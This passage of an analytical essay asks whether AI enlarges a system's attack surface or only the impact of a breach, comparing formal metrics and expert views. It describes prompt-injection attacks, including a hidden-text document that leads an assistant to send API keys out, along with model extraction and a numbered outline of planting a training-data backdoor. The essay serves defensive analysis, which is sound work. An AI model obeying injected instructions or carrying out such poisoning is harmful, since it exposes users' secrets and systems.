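# Does AI change a system's attack surface, or only the impact of a breach?

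## What an attack surface is and how it is measured

A computer system's attack surface is, roughly, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. Security teams mostly hear the term in advice to keep the attack surface small. Companies have now built artificial intelligence (AI) into mail programs, search tools, customer service and software development, and security practitioners disagree about whether this has changed the attack surface. Some say that attackers still get in through the same interfaces, stolen passwords and software flaws as before, and that AI only increases the damage they can do once inside. Others say that AI adds ways in, or that the old ways in now lead to a new kind of flaw.

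Defenders need the answer to decide where to spend their effort. If AI only increases the damage from a breach, they need more of the usual security work, such as patching and login controls, and tight limits on what the AI system may read and do. If AI adds ways in, defenders have to find and monitor them, and some may be in places no security department has checked before, such as the data a model learns from. If a new kind of flaw sits behind an old interface, the list of interfaces won't change, even though the flaw is open to attack.

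In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment on the security of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a database. The first question in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is which threats to agents are distinct from those to traditional software. The introduction counts flaws in login checks and memory handling as risks that agents share with other software. It lists as novel the risks from hostile data that reaches a model during training or use, backdoors deliberately planted in a model, and models that do harm although nobody has tampered with them. In response, the Cybersecurity Coalition called agentic AI an evolution of AI and not a new paradigm, and wanted NIST to build on existing standards, according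 to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Another response, *Agent Security RFI*, however, describes structural factors that give agents security needs of their own.

### AI as the target and AI as the tool

This claim is often confused with a different one, about how AI helps attackers. Some writers conclude from the way it helps them that nothing about security has really changed. In TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones*, the head of penetration testing (authorised break-ins on a client's behalf) at the security firm LevelBlue writes that organisations have largely the same weaknesses as five or ten years ago: unpatched systems, weak identity controls, excessive privileges and insecure links to third parties. The writer argues that AI changes the speed and scale at which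 attackers find and use these weaknesses, and worries that boards will buy AI-specific products while the old gaps stay open.

That may well be right, but it concerns the attacker's tools rather than the target. An attacker with a fast AI system can go after a payroll server that has no AI in it, and a person working without AI can write a malicious email for somebody's AI assistant to read. A claim about attackers' tools can therefore be true or false independently of a claim about targets. The LevelBlue writer also discusses attacks on companies' own AI systems, calling them "extensions of familiar concepts" because checking inputs and vetting suppliers were always part of security. This argument is about the target, so the evidence about speed doesn't support it. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk*, Eoin Higgins calls it an open question whether the attack on Hugging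 Face, a company that hosts AI models, marks a new risk or more of a known one. Because AI agents carried out that attack, much of what can be learned from it also concerns attackers rather than targets.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of guidelines for organisations, has separate focus areas for securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. Cuthill said when NIST released the draft that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three. Only the first bears on whether AI changes a system's own attack surface.

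### The parts of an AI system

Treating "the AI" as one thing causes a good deal of confusion. NIST describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of OpenClaw, an agent system that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw's parts include message connectors, a gateway, the model, an execution layer, installable plug-ins and the host computer with the secrets stored on it. A typical AI system, agent or not, has most of the following parts.

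- The model turns an input, such as a question with some documents attached, into an output. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it behaves. They sit in a file that somebody can copy or replace.
- The serving software loads the weights, passes requests to the model and returns the answers. It is ordinary program code and has ordinary bugs.
- The API (application programming interface) is where other programs send their requests. A gateway in front of it usually checks who is asking and keeps one user's session apart from another's.
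- Retrieved documents are the web pages, files, messages or database records that the system looks up and places in the model's input, so that the model can answer from material that was not in its training data.
- Tools are functions that the model can call, for instance to send a message, run a command or query a database. The model writes the request and conventional software carries it out.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove the system's right to use those tools and services. OpenClaw's host machine holds API keys, session tokens and the keys for remote login.
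- The training pipeline gathers data, trains or adjusts the model and produces the weights. It runs before the system goes into use, often at a different company.

Most of this list would be familiar to someone who had never worked with AI. Jamshidi and colleagues treat every part of OpenClaw as deterministic except the model, which is probabilistic, so the same request may produce different actions. The list also depends heavily on where one draws the system's boundary. A company that rents a model through an API has no training pipeline inside its boundary, but it depends on someone else's.

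### A set of points

NIST's glossary of security terms defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The definition doesn't weight these points, so a login page that guards the canteen menu counts as much as one that guards the payroll. Because the attacker only has to be able to "try", a point counts whether or not it has a weakness, meaning a flaw that lets an attacker misuse it.

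Under this definition, we can determine whether AI changes a system's attack surface by drawing the system's boundary, listing the points that make up the attack surface before and after adding the AI, and comparing the two lists.

### A weighted sum

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the term informally for Windows, then worked with Jon Pincus and Jeannette Wing to turn the idea into a measurement. They found counting too crude, so they scored seven versions of Windows on 20 features that attackers often used, weighting each feature by how likely attackers were to use it. In an early follow-up, Pratyusa Manadhata and Wing tried the same method on four versions of Linux, but they found no basis for assigning weights and simply counted.

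Two technical reports from Carnegie Mellon University made the measurement more rigorous. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) defines the surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M contains the system's entry and exit points, which are the functions ("methods") in its code that receive data from outside or send data out, directly or through another function. C contains the channels, such as network connections, that let an outsider reach those functions. I contains the untrusted data items, which are files, cookies, database records and other data that persist between runs and that an outsider can also read or write. A document that an AI assistant retrieves is an untrusted data item if an outsider can write to it.

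Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, then give each item a weight:

weight = damage potential ÷ attacker effort

A method's damage potential depends on its privilege, meaning what the program may read, change or do while the method runs. An attacker who takes over a method running as root, the Unix account with full control of the machine, gains that control. The attacker's effort depends on the access rights they must first acquire, so a method that anyone on the internet can call takes much less effort to attack than one that only an administrator can call. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type, since a file can hold executable code while some other types of item cannot. The score consists of three separate sums, one each for methods, channels and data items.

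They tried it on two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. All of Cyrus's code runs under one special account, whose privilege they rated 4. They counted 75 entry and exit points that need no personal login (effort 1), 35 that need an ordinary login (effort 3) and 37 that need an administrator's (effort 4). Cyrus's methods therefore contribute 75 × 4/1 + 35 × 4/3 + 37 × 4/4, or a little under 384. The published scores are ⟨383.60, 3.25, 66.50⟩ for Cyrus and ⟨522.00, 2.25, 72.13⟩ for Courier. (The counts and values given for Courier's methods add up to about 474, but Cyrus scores lower either way.) Cyrus is the better choice for an administrator who fears that an attacker will gain privileges on the machine, and Courier is better for one who worries about open connections.

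The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can decide which system scores higher. The same report compares two file-transfer servers with nearly equal numbers of entry and exit points, 107 for ProFTPD and 109 for Wu-FTPD. With a small gap between the values for successive privilege levels and a large one between access levels, ProFTPD scores 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a wider privilege gap and a narrower access gap, ProFTPD scores higher, at 1785.3 to Wu-FTPD's 1672.1. On a measure like this, any percentage by which AI enlarges the attack surface also depends on the chosen weights.

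Some evidence supports the choice of inputs. Of the twenty experienced system administrators whom Manadhata and colleagues surveyed, 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a given resource, and 90% agreed that a method's privilege indicates the damage. In 110 Microsoft security bulletins, the severity rating rose with the privilege of the flawed method and fell as the access rights needed to reach it increased. Manadhata and colleagues had not checked any system's score against the attacks it later suffered. They illustrate the role of effort with the Sasser worm, which got into Windows 2000 and Windows XP through an interface that everyone could call. Windows Server 2003 had the same interface, but the worm did not affect it because Microsoft had restricted access to local administrators, so reaching the interface took far more effort.

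### Where impact comes into the definition

In this measure, Manadhata and colleagues count technical impact as damage, such as gaining a more powerful account. They leave out business impact, such as money lost, though they say their framework could include it. Whether AI changes "only the impact" under this measure therefore depends on the kind of impact. If the AI component runs with more privilege, so that an attacker who misuses it can do more, the weighted attack surface grows too. The weighted attack surface stays the same if the only change is that the records behind the component are worth more or the fines are higher.

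In the formal model, "attack surface" means the set and "attack surface measurement" means the weighted sum. One system has a larger attack surface than another only if it has every item the other has and at least one more. Its measurement can be larger with exactly the same set if some item now yields more damage or takes less effort. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing prove that adding an item creates new potential attacks, all else being equal. When an existing item's weight increases, their proof guarantees only that all the existing potential attacks remain.

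*Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use the phrase "attack surface", including research papers, magazine articles and technical reports. Of these, 459 (71%) neither defined the phrase nor cited a definition, 86 cited one, 48 gave their own, and 51 were irrelevant. The review grouped the cited definitions into six themes. One theme equates the attack surface with all the ways an attacker could cause damage. Another counts only weaknesses that a user can reach, so a flawless program has no attack surface. In a third, the phrase means the system's defences, such as firewalls. Collection stopped in mid-2016, well before AI assistants were common, so the figures cannot show how people in the AI dispute use the phrase. But two of those people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about its attack surface if they used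 different definitions.

Recent work on agents has gone further in folding impact into the term. For OpenClaw, Jamshidi and colleagues define the attack surface as

A = Σ P × I × γ × λ

where the sum runs over the exposed interfaces. P is the measured chance that an attack through the interface succeeds. I is the impact, taken as the share of the system's resources, credentials and other objects that the attacker can then reach. The factor γ stands for the gain in privilege, and λ for how long the exposure lasts before somebody fixes it. All four lie between 0 and 1. With this metric nobody can say that AI changes the impact and leaves the attack surface alone, because a larger I makes a larger A.

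The metric is inconsistent, because A can exceed 1 when there are several interfaces, yet one of the paper's rules for combining agents treats it as a probability. The paper's experiments still show that exposure can grow with no change in the models. The chance of compromise was 0.24 with a single agent and 0.86 with seven agents, when the system carried out an action if any one of them proposed it. Seven independent attempts, each with a 0.24 chance of success, would give 0.85, so the rule alone accounts for nearly all of the rise.

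### A mail service, before and after

An invented example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose a small mail service has two methods. One accepts incoming messages (privilege 1, effort 1) and the other searches a user's mailbox (privilege 2, effort 2, since the user has to log in). The service also has one channel, the network connection, and one stored data item, the text of the messages, each with damage 1 and effort 1. All four resources have a weight of 1, so the service scores ⟨2, 1, 1⟩ for methods, channels and data.

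The company now replaces the search method with an AI assistant. Users reach it through the same search box with the same login, so the effort stays at 2, but the assistant can read every folder and can send and delete mail, which puts its privilege at 6. The service used to only display the stored text, but the assistant reads it, so a sentence in a message can act as an instruction to the assistant. This attack is called prompt injection, and it raises the text's damage value to 4. The effort stays at 1 because anybody can send an email.

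The company later gives the assistant a tool that fetches web pages. The tool is a new method that runs with the assistant's privilege of 6. The effort for an attacker is 1, because anyone can publish a page. The tool also needs a new channel to the web.

| Resource | Original service | With the assistant | With web fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a message (method) | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
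| Search, later the assistant (method) | 2/2 = 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 6/2 = 3 |
| Fetch a web page (method) | none | none | 6/1 = 6 |
| Mail connection (channel) | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Web connection (channel) | none | none | 1/1 = 1 |
| Message text (data item) | 1/1 = 1 | 4/1 = 4 | 4/1 = 4 |
| Number of resources | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Score | ⟨2, 1, 1⟩ | ⟨4, 1, 4⟩ | ⟨10, 2, 4⟩ |

The assistant leaves the attack surface unchanged on NIST's definition, because outsiders can reach the service at the same points as before and there are still four resources. On the weighted measure, however, the methods score has doubled and the data score has quadrupled. Both people in the argument are therefore describing the mail service correctly. Web fetching is the easier case, because it adds points however they are counted, and the weights only affect how much those points matter.

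The value of 4 for message text is debatable. In the 2007 survey, the administrators who disagreed with rating data items by type said that the damage depends on the methods that process the data. In response, Manadhata and colleagues suggested that every data item should perhaps get the same value. The assistant would then raise the score to ⟨4, 1, 1⟩, with the whole increase in the methods column. But the objection could also be a reason to raise the text's damage value, since a more powerful method now processes the same text.

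The count of four is also correct only if the assistant runs inside the mail company's own system. If the company instead sends each request to a model at another firm, the service opens a connection to that firm and receives results over it. That connection is a new point on the boundary, so even the plain count goes up before anybody adds web fetching.

### Expected loss

A way round the quarrel over words is to ask what a defender stands to lose. Call an entry point any place where data from outside reaches the system, be it an API call, a login, an uploaded file or a retrieved web page. This is wider than the 2007 usage and takes in channels and data items as well as methods. Then

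expected loss = Σ (chance of a successful attack × damage if it succeeds)

with one term for each entry point, over some fixed period such as a year. Damage here includes business harm.

The formula is standard in risk analysis, and Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing compare their own measure to it. In their version, the chance is the probability that a method has an exploitable flaw, and the ratio of damage to effort represents the consequence. They set every probability to 1, arguing that flaws are hard to predict and that a method with no known flaw today may turn out to have one tomorrow. This is a sensible rule for cautious designers, but it makes the measure poorly suited to one side of the AI dispute. People who think AI puts a new kind of weakness behind an old entry point are claiming that the probability has risen, and the measure can't reflect that because the probability is already set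 to 1. In the mail example, the new weakness shows up only because the damage value of the text also rose.

They also point out that such sums can mislead. A system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 scores worse than a system with a single entry point of weight 999, yet the first is intuitively safer because one successful attack on the second would be catastrophic. They reply that the measure is meant for comparing similar systems, in which such extremes should not arise. It is doubtful that a modest program is still similar to its earlier version after it gains an agent with access to everything. The expected-loss sum has the same problem, because an average can hide a rare disaster. It also treats entry points as separate, when a real attacker may need to use two of them in a row.

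With those reservations, the sum gives each position in the dispute a definite meaning. AI could add terms, as the web-fetching tool does, or it could raise the chance of success or the damage in an existing term. If both rise at the same entry point, their effects multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack through message text used to have a 1% chance of success in a year and would have cost the mail company $100,000, and that with the assistant the chance is 5% and the cost $400,000. The expected loss rises from $1,000 to $20,000. The higher chance alone would have added $4,000, and the higher damage alone $3,000. The other $12,000 of the increase appears only because both rose together, so it cannot be attributed to the entry point or the impact alone, and the company could remove it by returning either the chance or the damage to its earlier level.

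## The view that the entry points are the same and only the impact differs

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published one of the plainest statements behind this view. Lai and Spring (2023), then the agency's AI security lead and a senior technical adviser, write in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system", and complain that discussions of AI "swirl with mysticism". They want AI makers to follow the same practices as other software makers, such as shipping products that are secure without extra configuration, giving each known flaw a public identifier and stopping model files from running untrusted code.

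An attacker who wants an image-recognition system to give wrong answers could alter an image so that the model misjudges it, an attack called evasion. Lai and Spring also point out that breaking into the underlying system achieves the same goal, and that attackers already know how to do this when the non-AI parts have known flaws. They therefore consider AI-specific problems "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure".

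This is a claim about what to fix first. Lai and Spring accept that some AI-specific problems will remain after developers adopt ordinary good practice. They call inputs that force a misclassification "conceptually similar" to ordinary failures to check input, but "practically different". They don't explain the practical difference, and much of the later dispute is about it.

CISA has since repeated the claim that AI is software, but it has not said that the attack surface stays the same. In September 2025, CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* web page still said that AI might differ from traditional software but that "fundamental security practices still apply". In May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from four other countries issued joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The six agencies write that "AI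 systems are fundamentally IT systems" and recommend managing AI security within existing frameworks. But they also write that every component of an agent system "widens the attack surface", and that agents bring risks beyond those of traditional software. CISA's announcement of the guidance (2026) refers to "new cybersecurity risks", though one of its examples, privilege escalation (gaining more access than one should have), is an old problem. The guidance therefore supports the advice to start with ordinary security, but not the claim that AI changes only the impact.

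### The form of the argument

The fact that AI is software doesn't settle the question. A web browser is software too, and installing one on a payroll server would give attackers more to aim at. To conclude that only the impact differs, one needs three claims:

1. An AI system has the same entry points as a conventional system.
2. The weaknesses at those entry points are the same.
3. A successful attack does more damage, because the AI system can reach more data or has more privilege.

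In the expected-loss sum, only damage figures would then go up.

The claim that the entry points are the same could mean that AI systems have the same kinds of entry point as other systems, or that adding AI to a particular system doesn't increase its number of entry points. The first can be true when the second is false, just as a house with a second front door has more entrances but no new kind of entrance.

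### A web service and an AI service compared

Imagine a company that runs a booking website and adds an AI assistant, which answers customers' questions and changes their bookings.

An attacker can send the website's public API a request it should refuse, such as one that asks for another customer's record or hides database commands in a form field. The assistant's API is ordinary code and can fail in the same ways. The security company Sophos lists such flaws among the risks to web applications that serve AI. With AI, a properly formed request from a paying customer can also be an attack. The customer might send thousands of questions and use the answers to build a copy of the model (model extraction), or might word a question so that the model ignores the company's instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *API Security in the AI Era* argues that AI changes the threat model for APIs and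 not only the scale. Its reasons include that these APIs are publicly documented, change rapidly and often get little monitoring, all of which can also be true of an API without AI.

At the login page, attackers trick users into revealing passwords, reuse passwords leaked from other sites, or steal the session cookie that keeps a user logged in. These attacks don't depend on whether there is an AI assistant behind the login. An agent that works inside the user's browser does make a difference, because it acts through sessions the user has already opened. An attacker who can steer the agent with text on a web page doesn't need to steal the cookie.

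Programs also log in, through service accounts, using keys or tokens. An attacker who finds a key in published code or a badly protected file can use it as the program would. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly. People made all of these mistakes before there were agents. AI mainly increases the number of such accounts and what they can reach. Tenable's *The hidden cost of AI speed* reports that 52% of non-human identities (accounts and roles that belong to programs) hold excessive permissions, and that 70% of the roles for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service were inactive, which leaves unused access in place. These are a security vendor's own figures, and the 52% isn't limited to AI, so it doesn't show whether AI accounts are worse than others.

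The website also depends on third-party packages. Attackers exploit known flaws in them, or publish a malicious package under a name that resembles a popular one. Both methods also work against AI projects. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sorted the security issues that developers of AI projects reported and put 945 of them under system and software, including 229 about code execution and 162 about memory and other resources. This is good evidence that AI projects have conventional weaknesses, although the largest group, with 325 issues, concerns runtime compatibility, and many of those may be useless to an attacker. Tools for agents are less familiar, because an agent may choose a tool by reading its description, which a booking website doesn't do with its software libraries. The six agencies note that agents choose persuasively described tools more often.

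Attackers search for storage that a company has left open to the internet, then copy or alter the data. An AI service stores chat logs and documents, and the same mistakes expose them. Sophos cites a misconfiguration of Redis, a common data store, that exposed private data from ChatGPT in March 2023. But an attacker may gain more from altering stored data when the system uses AI. A changed document can steer the assistant that later reads it, and changing the training data, known as poisoning, can alter the model's behaviour.

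Administration consoles fit the view best because adding an AI assistant changes only the damage an intruder can do, not the entry point or the weakness. An attacker looks for a console that is reachable from outside and has a default password or none. On the booking website, the intruder could already change prices and delete reservations. With the assistant installed, they could also rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to another tool.

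Finally, servers that run AI are open to the same attacks as other servers, such as exploits of unpatched software and floods of traffic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe "sponge attacks", in which an attacker submits inputs that consume excessive computing power, memory or API calls. A search query that takes minutes to run can strain a conventional website in the same way, so AI changes how much the attack consumes more than how it works.

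The conventional attacks also work against the AI service in all these cases, which strongly supports the claim that the kinds of entry point are the same. The claim that the weaknesses are the same is well supported for consoles and hosting, but less so for APIs, tools and stored documents, where text that would have no effect on conventional code can misdirect a model.

### The argument from identity

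Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, draws on his work at SpecterOps, a penetration-testing firm, to argue that an attacker may not care about the model at all. He says most organisations build applications around somebody else's model and connect it to a web front end, login services, databases and business software. In his view, "the real attack surface is everything around it".

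Van Tuyl argues that an assistant needs access to email, documents or customer records to be useful, and it gets this access through accounts and tokens. An attacker who takes over the assistant, or steals a token behind it, can reach whatever those accounts can reach. The attacker then proceeds as intruders have for years, by finding out what the identity has access to, stealing another token or session, and moving on to the next system. His main example is the Salesloft Drift breach, in which attackers used stolen tokens from a chatbot's connections to get into other systems.

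The six agencies illustrate this with an imaginary procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then exploits the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The agent is a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its privilege for someone who lacks it. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. If the agent had only been allowed to draft payments for a person to approve, the same compromise would have produced drafts that the person could reject.

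The argument explains well why the damage varies so much from one AI system to another. It also gives defenders a way to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise says that companies deploying agents can draw on established controls such as minimal privileges and isolated environments. But the argument only covers what happens after an attacker has gained control of something. Van Tuyl says that prompt injection is a new way to gain that control. He compares it to social engineering, the manipulation of people, and notes that the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

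The argument also doesn't show that the number of entry points stays the same. Van Tuyl says that AI deployments tend to create or depend on more service accounts, authorisations and tokens. As with the mail service, each new connection to an outside service, even one of a familiar kind, enlarges the attack surface under NIST's definition. Van Tuyl gives no counts for his claim that most of what his team finds is old mistakes, and his firm sells help with those mistakes, though he is still well placed to know what testers find.

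Experts can agree that the vulnerabilities are in the parts around the model without agreeing that the attack surface is unchanged. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes two comments that show this. One expert writes, "The model is not where the vulnerability is - it is in the AI system." Another expects the attack surface to grow faster than defenders can secure it, and lists agents, plug-ins, the supply chain and keys.

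### Schneier's comparison with cryptography

The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a related argument in 2020, before AI assistants were common, and reposted it on his blog, Schneier on Security, in 2023. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* begins with two well-known demonstrations of evasion. Researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that a model recognised as a gun, and put stickers on a stop sign so that a model read it as a speed limit. Schneier argues that hacking into the system and swapping the labels for "gun" and "turtle" would be far easier, and would work even on a model that no trick object could fool.

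He reasons the same way about theft. If attackers can copy a model by sending it carefully chosen queries, they can copy it more easily by breaking into the computer that stores it. Attackers who want the training data could try to reconstruct it from the model's answers, but exploiting an unpatched flaw in the server would be easier.

Schneier compares machine-learning security to cryptography, where researchers have spent decades finding mathematical ways to break ciphers. In practice, attackers mostly exploit the code, computer, network or operator that a cipher depends on, because all of these are less secure than the mathematics. Even ciphers that researchers consider broken can remain usable, since repeatedly breaking the mathematics is harder than breaking into the machine. Schneier expects most attacks on machine-learning systems to go through the surrounding software for the same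 reason.

He warns against concluding that defenders can ignore attacks on the model. Someone who can break a cipher can collect encrypted traffic in bulk and read it later, whereas hackers have to break into computers one at a time, so they must choose their targets. Attacks on a model fall somewhere in between. The attacker only has to send inputs to the system, as its owner intended, which is safer than breaking into the network and may scale better.

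Schneier also admits that machine learning is far less mathematically sound than cryptography, which weakens the comparison more than he acknowledges. Attackers bypass a good cipher because it is the strongest part of the system. If the model is a weak part, they may prefer to attack it directly. He expected the science to improve until the surrounding software became the weakest link.

Five years after he first made the argument, Schneier was much less hopeful about one kind of attack. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a demonstration by a researcher named Bargury, who hid a 300-word prompt in a document in tiny white text. The attacker shares the document to the victim's Google Drive. When the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, it follows the hidden prompt, searches the Drive for API keys and adds them to the web address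 of an image. Fetching the image sends the keys to the attacker's server. "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," Schneier writes. In a later passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), Schneier and Barath Raghavan attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism to mark which text in a model's input carries more authority.

Bargury's attack needs only a document and a victim who asks for a summary, with no break-in or mathematics. Schneier's original ranking still makes sense for copying a model or fooling an image classifier, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that reads strangers' documents and has access to private files.

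### A strong version and a modest one

The strong version of this view is that AI gives attackers nothing new to exploit, and the modest version is that what is new seldom matters in practice. *Dealing with AI Risk* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, comes closest to the strong version. It describes a large language model (LLM) as a combination of an API and a contractor who acts on the organisation's behalf, both of which organisations already know how to manage. The post adds that security teams have managed APIs and compliance teams have managed contractors, but neither has had to manage the two combined.

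That addition is a problem for the strong version, because a combination can have weaknesses that its parts lack. An API with a fixed set of functions can't be persuaded to do anything, and a contractor, who can be, will probably check with someone before following an instruction in a stranger's document to send out the company's keys.

The better-known holders of the view don't defend its strong version. Lai and Spring, Van Tuyl, and Schneier each name something that AI adds, as do AI vendors. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from vendors' policies on rewarding or handling reports of flaws. Some are conventional flaws in a new form, such as those involving model file formats, but the policies also list prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction. Vendors treated reports of model-specific attacks, such as poisoning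 and extraction, as eligible more than 80% of the time. They have little reason to invite reports of weaknesses they think don't exist, though the policies don't show how often attackers exploit the listed weaknesses.

The modest version has better evidence, most of it about evasion. Researchers often craft evasion attacks with gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change the model's output. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people in industry and could not identify a real attacker who did this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. It explains that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, that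 nobody designs these systems to answer outsiders' queries, and that attackers can't freely change the features of network traffic because those features constrain one another.

This finding shows that attackers avoid laborious methods, not that they avoid attacking the model. The same paper reports an argument that the most practical attacks on these detectors are simple, blind changes to the input, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries to it. An attacker who makes such changes is still trying to fool the model.

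*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that conventional attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, but adds a major condition, "assuming cyber access". Changing a label in a database is easy for someone already inside the system, but a fair comparison has to include the work of getting in.

The modest version is about how often attackers use each method, so breach records can test it, and it could be true one year and false the next. It doesn't answer whether AI changes the attack surface, at least on NIST's unweighted definition. It is mainly useful for deciding what to fix first, and even there, Lai and Spring's condition about systems that are "otherwise secure" means a company gets less reassurance from it as its ordinary security improves.

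### Is "untrusted input" one category?

I think the most serious objection is to the claim that the weaknesses are the same.

Prompt injection, poisoned training data and database commands hidden in a form are all untrusted input that a program handles badly, so defenders of that claim can say they are the same weakness. But almost any attack from outside fits that description, so few future attacks could count as new by that standard.

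*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives some support to the objection. It contrasts a model server that has no authentication with a tool description that contains hidden malicious instructions, and argues that such risks differ in "what it means to establish that the vulnerability exists". To check the server, a tester sends a request without a password and sees whether the server answers. To check the tool description, the tester has to show that a model will obey the instructions, and the result may vary between models or attempts.

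Proponents reply that security engineering has always grouped flaws this way. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has a single entry for improper input validation, CWE-20, which covers programs that may have little else in common. Sophos sorts attacks on AI under STRIDE, an established scheme with six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It puts poisoning under tampering and model extraction under information disclosure. Engineers can therefore start on an AI system with a checklist they already know.

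This defends the categories well, but it doesn't show that the weaknesses are the same. STRIDE sorts attacks by what the attacker achieves, so fitting AI attacks into it shows only that the harms are familiar. Sophos's article places prompt injection under both spoofing and information disclosure, but also says that machine learning "has spawned new classes of threats". Two flaws in the same category may also need quite different fixes. Developers can stop database commands typed into a form from running by sending the application's own command and the customer's text to the database separately. They can't do the same with a model's instructions and the documents it reads, which makes it much harder to argue that the two weaknesses are the same.

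## The view that AI adds entry points: training data, model files and queries

People who think that AI adds entry points rely mainly on attacks that start in places a conventional system may not have, such as the text a model was trained on. A prompt injection, by contrast, arrives in a document that the AI system was going to read anyway.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that the statistical nature of machine learning opens up ways to attack a system "beyond the threats faced by traditional software systems". Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the vulnerabilities of AI systems "in key ways, a subset of cyber vulnerabilities", because models are software programs. He wants companies to handle reports of flaws in AI through the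 procedures they already have. He also accepts that AI has some vulnerabilities of its own, so the two statements don't really conflict.

The taxonomy sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls. Someone attacking a generative model may control some of its training data, the parameters (weights) stored in its model files, the documents it reads while in use, or only the queries sent to it. Controlling the documents allows prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers and platforms around a model to older taxonomies, so the length of their list is not evidence of how often attackers target the model.

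### Training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model continues a text the way its training text usually continued. The procedure does not account for who wrote a passage or why.

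Poisoning takes advantage of this. Suppose an attacker wants to plant a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is in the input. The attack would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, and the behaviour it should set off.
2. The attacker writes documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger.
3. The attacker publishes the documents where developers collect training text. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its pages.
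4. A developer collects the documents along with everything else and trains a model on them.
5. The trigger turns up in the finished model's input, because the attacker or somebody else put it there.

An attacker can poison a model's training data without logging in to anything or exploiting a bug in the developer's software. Poisoning can make a model worse at everything, but developers usually notice that from its test scores. It can also plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger.

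Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world and list only a few documented cases. In 2016, Microsoft took down Tay, its Twitter chatbot, after users poisoned it through conversation in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, to make it misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so an attacker could try something, watch the result and try again. An attacker gets no such feedback from a language model trained once on text collected beforehand.

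Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Because larger models train on more text, this assumption gave another reason to think that large language models were safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained three models for each combination.

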